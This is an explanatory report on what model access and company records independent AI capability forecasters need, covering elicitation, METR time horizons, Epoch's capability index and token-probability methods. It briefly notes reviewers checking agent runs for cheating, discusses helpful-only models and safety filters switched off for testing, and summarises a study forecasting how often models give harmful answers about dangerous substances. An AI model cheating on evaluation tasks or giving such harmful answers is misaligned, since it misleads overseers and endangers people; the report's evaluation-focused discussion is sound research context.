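# What Access to AI Models and Company Records Independent Capability Forecasters Need

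## What do capability forecasters do, and what access can they be given?

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement of what AI systems not yet built, or not yet tested, will be able to do. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2028 some AI system will complete half of all software tasks that take a skilled engineer three months. AI companies make such forecasts for their own planning, and independent capability forecasters make them from outside. The independent forecasters include Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training and test results; METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. They have no model to sell, which is a reason to listen to them, but they see far less of the systems than the people who build them.

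How much access matters depends on the forecasting method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviews four methods: expert surveys, prediction markets and other crowd forecasts, forecasting models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. Surveys and markets need no access to any AI model, though their forecasts change a great deal. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for human-level general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Access matters most for the methods based on computing power or trends, because they need measurements. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes society. A capability probably first exists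 inside the company that developed it, when outsiders may have no access to the system.

### Evaluation, elicitation and forecasting

Capability forecasting is easily confused with evaluation and elicitation. Capability evaluation measures what a model does now. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of that model, through prompting, tools or further training. Forecasting predicts what later models will do, before anyone outside the company has tested them.

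Results from AISI's *More compute, more capability* show why the difference matters. AISI gave a set of narrow hacking tasks to AI agents, which are models that act in many steps through tools such as a command line. It then estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

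An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million tokens correctly measures what the model can do within that budget, and needs only the model and the tasks. Finding out what the model could do with more takes a larger budget, raised until the scores stop climbing, and probably better tools. A forecaster also has to repeat the exercise on older models, because the budget affects the trend as well as the level, and extrapolating from low-budget scores would get both wrong. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In the time the low-budget trend takes to double five times (a 32-fold rise), the high-budget trend would double eight times (256-fold). The effect varies by subject. On a set of health questions, every model's scores levelled off within its usual budget.

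To re-measure old models, forecasters also need those models to still run. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), an early list of what outside scrutiny requires, includes earlier model versions for a similar reason and notes that companies often withdraw them.

Elicitation can raise scores as much as a new generation of models does. METR (2024) ran agents on 195 fairly easy tasks. The raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them. After OpenAI's further training the figure was 30%, a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own additions brought it to 38%, although the last 8 points could be noise. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and thought full access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) might have raised the figure further. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research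 that equates the gains from elicitation with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A jump between two published scores may therefore come from a better model or a better test setup, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes the stricter view that a capability claim that doesn't state its elicitation method is a claim about a testing configuration.

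AISI thinks elicitation experiments might themselves serve as forecasts that take few resources, because what takes effort to extract from today's model may come easily from the next, but so far this is only a hope. Even perfect elicitation of every existing model would show only past progress, and a forecaster would still have to decide whether the trend will continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many models on one scale, found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and extended the trend three years ahead. It also warned that this method ignores whatever drives the trend, which may change if computing for training grows more slowly. Trends can also accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

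### The chain from computing to real work

To understand what drives capabilities, a forecaster has to trace the steps between a company's inputs and what its models can do. The company puts computing and research effort into training, which lowers the pretraining loss. This loss is the average error a base model makes in predicting unseen text, and a base model is one that has completed only the first, largest stage of training. Lower loss usually comes with higher scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and higher scores are some evidence of ability to do real work.

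| Link in the chain | What the forecaster wants to know | Access that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and research effort | How much computing goes into training and experiments; how far AI speeds up the research | Compute logs, research records, work inside the company |
| Pretraining loss | How prediction error falls during training and from model to model | Loss curves, checkpoints, token probabilities |
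| Benchmark scores | Results under strong elicitation, for old models as well as new | API access, fine-tuning, activations |
| Real-world ability | Whether people get more work done | Field trials with ordinary access, company records of use |

These links are all inexact. The same amount of computing does not always produce the same capability, and Sarma and colleagues add that figures on inputs are often proprietary or hard to verify. They consider how much AI already speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. Companies can track this directly, and they think outsiders who have to infer it from indirect signs will do far worse.

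A model's loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, so a forecaster who knows next year's loss exactly could still miss when a model will gain that ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses this problem.

The step from benchmark results to real work may be the least reliable. METR (2026) points out that test problems in AI research often look little like frontier work, so an agent could solve textbook exercises and still add nothing to a highly optimised training method. Asking staff helps only a little. Self-reported estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity include one of around four times and one of around two, both with heavy caveats. Controlled trials also go out of date quickly. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the models of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while more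 recent ones seem to speed developers up.

METR plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems across the whole industry by combining evaluations and extrapolation with evidence of real-world effects and information it requests from companies (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). A capability forecast calls for much the same mix.

### What a forecaster physically receives

Any paying customer has API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send text to a model over a network and get text back, thousands of times if needed. The model stays on the company's computers. A company may also let outside testers use special versions, such as a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

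The next deeper level of access is to the model's logits. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where z is the logit. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An ordinary customer sees only the token the model picked, while a forecaster with this access also receives these numbers for the whole vocabulary or for the few most likely tokens.

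Forecasters can also calculate the loss from these probabilities. If the real text continues with the most likely of those three tokens, the error at that point is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. The loss is the average of these errors over a long text, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss. Forecasters can measure the pretraining loss this way only if the company gives them access to the base model.

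Activations are the numbers computed inside a model as it processes an input. The raw data is very large, with values for every token at every layer, but researchers can study it without downloading it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes tools that let researchers write code specifying which internal values to read or change, which a remote server then runs during the model's computation. The server can return as little as one score from a probe, a simple classifier that the researcher trains on activations. NDIF offers this for open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it demonstrates the method where there is little to keep secret.

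To fine-tune a model, the forecaster uploads a file of examples, the company trains the model further on them, and the forecaster gets a private model name to query. The altered weights stay on the company's servers. Some arrangements would also let the forecaster train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or supply a custom loss function, the formula whose value training reduces.

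A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point during its training. If the model is open, forecasters can download the checkpoint as a file. A company would more likely give them a list of model names, one per checkpoint, and they would query each one like any other model. A loss curve is just two columns of numbers, training step and error.

Compute logs are a company's records of how much computing its training runs, experiments and deployed models used. They might look like a spreadsheet with one row per job, listing the number and type of chips, the hours they ran and the purpose. A company can share these logs without giving an outsider access to a model. The outsider might receive the rows, yearly totals, or only a signed statement that the total is below some figure.

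### Structured access, and what researchers asked for

A company could satisfy most requests about a model by handing over its weights, but whoever has the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the company cannot take back what it has shared. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and proposed an alternative, in which the company lets people use the model through an interface but withholds the information needed to recreate it. The company can then limit what users do with the model and end their access at any time. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example.

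Shevlane's main concern was misuse, but the chapter also considers outside research. A researcher might upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the private model and return the results. Shevlane acknowledges that this lets the developer decide who studies what, but says governments could require a minimum of access for outside researchers.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. It sorts the access researchers might want into five kinds: sampling (text, logits and control over how the model picks tokens), fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and "meta" access to training data, checkpoints, related models and technical facts. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 relied on a model built by their own organisation,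 compared with one of the 18 academic papers.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models. In one case from the literature, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method and learned after publication that the developer had never used that method on it. Yet many researchers who evaluate models found ordinary sampling good enough for now, though expensive. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with logits, fine-tuning, stable old versions, better documentation and families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size. They left out access to model internals because they considered it too sensitive and the methods for using internals too immature.

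The study did not cover forecasting among its four research areas, and its finding that sampling is good enough concerns evaluation. Some of the rarer items on its list matter more to a forecaster. For instance, forecasters can use model families to study scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size or compute and its loss. Knowing the models' relative sizes may be enough for this.

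### The Charnock taxonomy

There is no shared operational definition of access, according to *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published after a meeting of about 40 experts on access for outside evaluators, regulators and researchers. The most detailed attempt at a definition is in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which treats model access, model information and time as separate axes. A company can provide a lot on one axis and little on another, and a lot on one only partly makes up for too little on the others. For example, an evaluator with full access to a model's internals but only five days to use it will not get much done.

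Model access ranges from black-box (outputs only) through grey-box (a partial view of the internals) to white-box (full use of the internals). Model information covers training data, deployment settings, the company's own evaluations and its safety measures. The taxonomy combines these into three access levels, which Charnock and colleagues match to phrases in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

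| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, safety filters on or off | Mostly minimal: system prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method | Adds inference settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
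| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations, logits and gradients (the signals that adjust weights in training), custom loss functions | Adds detailed make-up of the training data, agent design, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators usually had less access than the lowest row describes. Those evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless thought companies could clearly provide AL2.

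The access-level scheme was designed for testing finished or nearly finished models for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't fit forecasting well. It classes checkpoints as black-box access, the lowest level, because a tester only has to query them. That is a sensible measure of how far an outsider reaches into the model, but a series of checkpoints is among the more revealing things a company could offer a forecaster, because it shows abilities developing. If the checkpoints came from pretraining, a forecaster who also had the token probabilities included in AL2 could calculate a loss curve on texts of their own choosing.

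Forecasters also work on a longer timescale than evaluators, who count the working days before a release. Forecasters need comparable measurements across several generations of models, which may take years to collect.

The larger gap is in the information axis, where none of the four kinds includes compute records, even at the comprehensive level. A company could grant full AL3 access, including activations and internal test reports, and the forecaster would still not know how much compute went into the model or how much the company has set aside for the next one.

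## How far do public data and ordinary API access get a forecaster?

Most published capability forecasts use only released models, test scores and release dates, all of which a paying customer can get. Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's time horizons or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. They can also use observational scaling laws, which predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others.

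### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. It then connects the model to a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and feeds back the results), adjusts the setup on some practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that used up their tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

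METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, p is 50%. For p to be 80%, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal ln 4, about 1.39. If β were 0.7, that would put *t* about two halvings below *h*, so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours.

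A model with a 2-hour horizon is estimated to succeed about half the time on 2-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any particular task may be far from even. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes a constant doubling time. In March 2025 it put the doubling time at about seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports shorter doubling times from METR's updated data, four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and three months for 2025 alone. Estimates for the same period also change as results come in. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt,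 2025) had estimated 135 days, or about four and a half months, for that year's models.

The time-horizon method treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. The distortion therefore mainly affects the part of the trend when leading models had horizons of a few minutes, and it affects a forecast that starts from today's frontier only through the growth rate estimated from the trend.

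### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

Companies and researchers have tested different models on different benchmarks, and 60% on an easy benchmark means less than 60% on a hard one. Epoch AI handles this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through the formula

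score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, if other models link the tests. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predicted score, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

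In Epoch AI's figures from summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the interval spans about five and a half months of progress. Adding half a year's growth to Claude Fable 5's June score gives a forecast of about 169.5 for December 2026.

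Scores can change long after a model's release, because new results alter the estimated difficulty of the tests. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By summer, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. The intervals overlapped both times, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model was more capable than the other.

Epoch AI also fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the ECI, time horizons and two other measures, then checked their predictions against later data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the three measures that had accelerated. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows models five attempts to submit working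 code and no outside tools. The accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore agree partly because both lean towards these subjects.

### Observational scaling laws

Researchers usually derive scaling laws by training a series of models of different sizes, which few outsiders can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses about 100 existing public models. The paper summarizes their scores on standard tests with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying quantities behind many correlated ones. Three such quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores.

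Within one family of models, such as Meta's Llama, these capability measures rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. The last step is an S-curve from the capability measures to the score on some harder task:

target score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·S + b)))

Here S is the list of capability measures, and the forecaster fits w and b on weaker models. Ruan and colleagues then checked the curve against stronger models. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests, and they found that several abilities other researchers had described as appearing suddenly followed smooth curves.

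This is a lot to get from public scores, but it only predicts the score on the harder task for a model with a given general capability. The forecaster still has to predict when a model will reach that capability. Using compute to do so requires outside estimates of the compute used for closed models. The models in the study also predate the reasoning models of late 2024, after which capability began to rise faster, so an old curve relating compute to capability could give dates that are much too late.

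### A six-month forecast and its errors

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(182/105), or about 3.3, in six months. Multiplying the estimate and the ends of its interval by that factor gives a November forecast of roughly 53 hours, with a range of 28 to 183 hours.

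That range doesn't include uncertainty about the growth rate. The central forecast would be 64 hours with a three-month doubling time and 29 hours with the old seven-month one, which differ by a factor of 2.2. The interval for the starting value spans a factor of 6.5, so uncertainty about the starting value matters more over six months. The two matter equally at about 14 months, and uncertainty about the growth rate matters more in longer forecasts.

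The central forecast was fairly accurate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast was about six weeks too early. But METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so some of the agreement may be luck.

Deeper access to the model would have narrowed the 28-to-183 range very little. METR's intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks, and having the model's weights would not have added any. METR computes the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve each time. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the scores of leading models when it was published, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a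 horizon considerably.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not test. Testing this requires data from METR, not from an AI company.

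| Source of error | Rough size in the example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few long tasks | Factor of 6.5 from end to end | More long tasks |
| Human completion times | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way | More human attempts, and data on who attempted what |
| Growth rate over six months | Factor of 2.2 between three- and seven-month doubling | Partly, knowledge of a company's training plans |
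| An unreleased model three months ahead | Factor of 1.8 | Testing before release |
| Weak elicitation | Varies by model and budget | Larger budgets, better tools, perhaps fine-tuning |

### METR's update of November 2026

METR had been warning since May that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update for the last quarter of 2026, covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research. The new test set has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

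Longer tasks are harder to time. For a task that takes a week, METR has to pay at least one person, and preferably several, for a week, and some of them will fail. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates. The longer tasks let forecasters measure more capable models, but the measurements are less reliable.

The open-ended tasks are harder still. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did make some progress on the first task, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from a few verbal grades, and METR has too few judgement tasks to predict how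 quickly models will improve at them.

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures of this kind from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, and the ECI-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

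Some of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees leave things out, rely on shared background and may ask for things that nobody could do. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than anything in the table above, and Naam could calculate it only because two companies had published usage records. For forecasts of real work, such records may be more useful than any deeper access to a model.

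Forecasters outside AI companies can learn some of what they need by testing models on their own work. Epoch AI tested six models this way, including the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The record of outside forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the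 figure was $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

This ranking doesn't by itself show that access improves forecasts, even though the people who could see inside the companies came closest. AI experts also did better than superforecasters, and many of those experts had no inside access either. They presumably knew which public evidence to take seriously. Company leaders also have reasons to be optimistic in public, so in a period of surprisingly fast progress their forecasts could have been accurate without inside knowledge.

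Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published the reasoning behind a forecast, which makes it easier to separate the effects of access and judgement. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

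Cotra had the data to make a higher forecast. Extending a 105-day doubling time from the same starting model gives about 68 hours for the end of 2026. METR had raised the possibility of a speed-up in its first paper, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* showed four leading models of 2025 arriving one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend. Cotra had to judge which trend to extend, and by November models had reached a time horizon of a working week, which falls between Cotra's forecast and the 68-hour figure. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast too little progress. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

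The evidence that access helps is stronger for forecasts about AI research itself. In November 2026 METR published an assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Tom Davidson, an outside forecaster, read it and moved strongly towards shorter timelines. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. So the misses on benchmarks look mostly like errors of judgement, while estimates of how much AI speeds up research also suffered from missing information.

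### Where public access falls short

Public tests leave out whatever companies haven't released. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw evidence about progress inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Public data is incomplete even for released models. In May, METR's chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, because METR doesn't have the staff to test everything.

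Safeguards can make a released model look less capable than it is. METR's task set includes cybersecurity tasks, and a model fails any task it refuses. If refusals halved every model's measured horizon, forecasts would run one doubling late, about 105 days, but the estimated growth rate would still be correct. Safeguards that tighten over time would distort the growth rate too. If refusals had no effect at the start of a year but halved the measured horizon by the end, a true doubling time of 105 days would look like 147, and extrapolations would be too slow. A forecaster with access to a helpful-only version of the model could check for this.

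Rate limits and prices are less serious obstacles, but they restrict who can do the work. A full time-horizon test has about 1,000 runs. If each run used 50 million tokens, AISI's larger per-task budget, the test would use 50 billion tokens and cost $100,000 at an illustrative $2 per million. A cap on tokens per minute can also make a day of computing take weeks. Higher limits and research credits would fix both problems without revealing anything new about the model.

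Product names are unreliable labels for a time series because the model behind a name can change. In Epoch AI's summer figures, the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and the March 2025 version scored 137.1. That 4-point difference equals more than three months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. Forecasters can account for dated versions like these, but they may mistake an unannounced change for noise in the test.

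Saturated tests, on which the best models pass nearly everything, limit even a forecaster with an unlimited budget. Locating the 50% point on the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. METR (2026) notes that its intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around a central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. Some tasks may also be too familiar to the models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's original set, have public solutions that models have probably seen in training. An outsider can replace those tasks with private ones, but only the company can check what was in the training data.

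### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much, an argument that also bears on forecasting. Such auditors find only the failures that their inputs happen to trigger. They can't examine the parts of a system separately or reliably learn why it gave an answer. With white-box access, they could use gradients to search for harmful inputs, study the internals, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, code and the company's own test results.

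Mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician and algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil, published a reply titled "Black box auditing is fine". The case for black-box methods is clearest for something like a hiring system. If the system rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, an auditor can establish that from applications and decisions. The internals might explain the result, but the auditor doesn't need them to know that the harm is real.

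Forecasting is closer to the hiring case on this point. An audit for dangerous behaviour may depend on finding one rare input, and failing to find it proves little. A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so a one-in-a-million failure won't noticeably change it. Black-box tests also have an advantage that grows over time, because forecasters can run the same test on every company's models and other people can repeat it. If only one company granted access to internals, the new measurements would be hard to put on the same trend line.

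The argument about hidden abilities applies to forecasting too, particularly if the hidden part grows from one generation of models to the next. Fine-tuning access to a few models released over several years, or helpful-only versions of them, would let a forecaster estimate how much ability is hidden and whether that amount is growing, without white-box access to every model.

Outside-the-box access matters even more to a forecaster than to an auditor, who has a finished system to examine. In mid-2024, the public ECI trend was about 6 points a year, and no amount of testing or probing released models would have revealed that the trend was about to more than double. OpenAI was then preparing its first reasoning models, and a forecaster who had seen their early results would have had reason to expect the change.

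## What do token probabilities and internal activations add?

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a model that never solves it will both score zero on an ordinary test. A forecaster wants to tell them apart because the first model's successor might solve the problem once in 100 attempts. Token probabilities can reveal this kind of progress before pass-or-fail scores change.

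If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, n has to be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. A skill that works once in 10,000 attempts therefore needs about 30,000 attempts. Long agent tasks can use a million tokens per attempt, so testing a single task this way would cost $60,000 at an illustrative $2 per million tokens.

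A forecaster can calculate the probability that a model would write an exact short answer with one pass through the model. The forecaster submits the question followed by the answer, reads the probability the model gives each token of the answer, and multiplies these probabilities together. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, its probability is 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

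Progress at this level can be regular enough to forecast from, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, showed by brute force. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On each problem they kept sampling until a model had succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 tries. Small models that an ordinary test would score at zero had success rates of around one in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with size. The curve they fitted was

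p = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α come from the data. Using only the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's score on a coding test to within 0.05% before training it.

A forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to model size. Suppose that doubling a model's size raises its success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who expects another tenfold gain from each further doubling would predict 1 in 100 and then 1 in 10. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, −ln p, where p is the success rate, falls by a quarter with each doubling, which gives about 1 in 180 and then 1 in 50. But on some tasks the models improved faster than the formula allows, so forecasters can't safely use it as a default either.

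Hu and colleagues had a good reason to sample instead of reading token probabilities: a coding problem has many correct solutions, so the probability of one reference solution understates the chance of success. Even a fixed answer can be split into tokens in more than one way. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has at least three ways to write "123". Reading token probabilities in one pass works best for short answers with a single accepted form.

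### Why multiple-choice scores are still hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions have that form, yet their scores are notoriously hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traced the problem through the steps that turn probabilities into scores. The study used 12 benchmarks and five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and calculated how closely the result on each question tracked training compute.

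On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Marking the model's most probable option right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

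Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other 0.6 is split evenly, at 0.2 per wrong option, but wrong if it all falls on one of them. These differences don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, didn't restore predictability because it also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options.

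A forecaster therefore needs the probability of every option, and an API that returns only the few most likely tokens may leave some out. Even with every probability, the forecaster has to extrapolate each wrong option separately to predict the final score. Schaeffer and colleagues found hints that this might be possible but did not settle the question, because the probabilities on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one. Token probabilities are better evidence that a model is improving than of when it will pass.

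### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Probabilities can also predict how one model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour. The behaviour here was a specific harmful answer, so measuring its probability needed only one pass per query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

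Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method takes the ten highest in a small sample, converts each probability p to −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the line gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The curve has the same form as Hu and colleagues', with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters.

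When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Another version of the experiment counted any useful answer, which required sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million responses in all. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but this version lost the reduction in sampling that reading probabilities had allowed.

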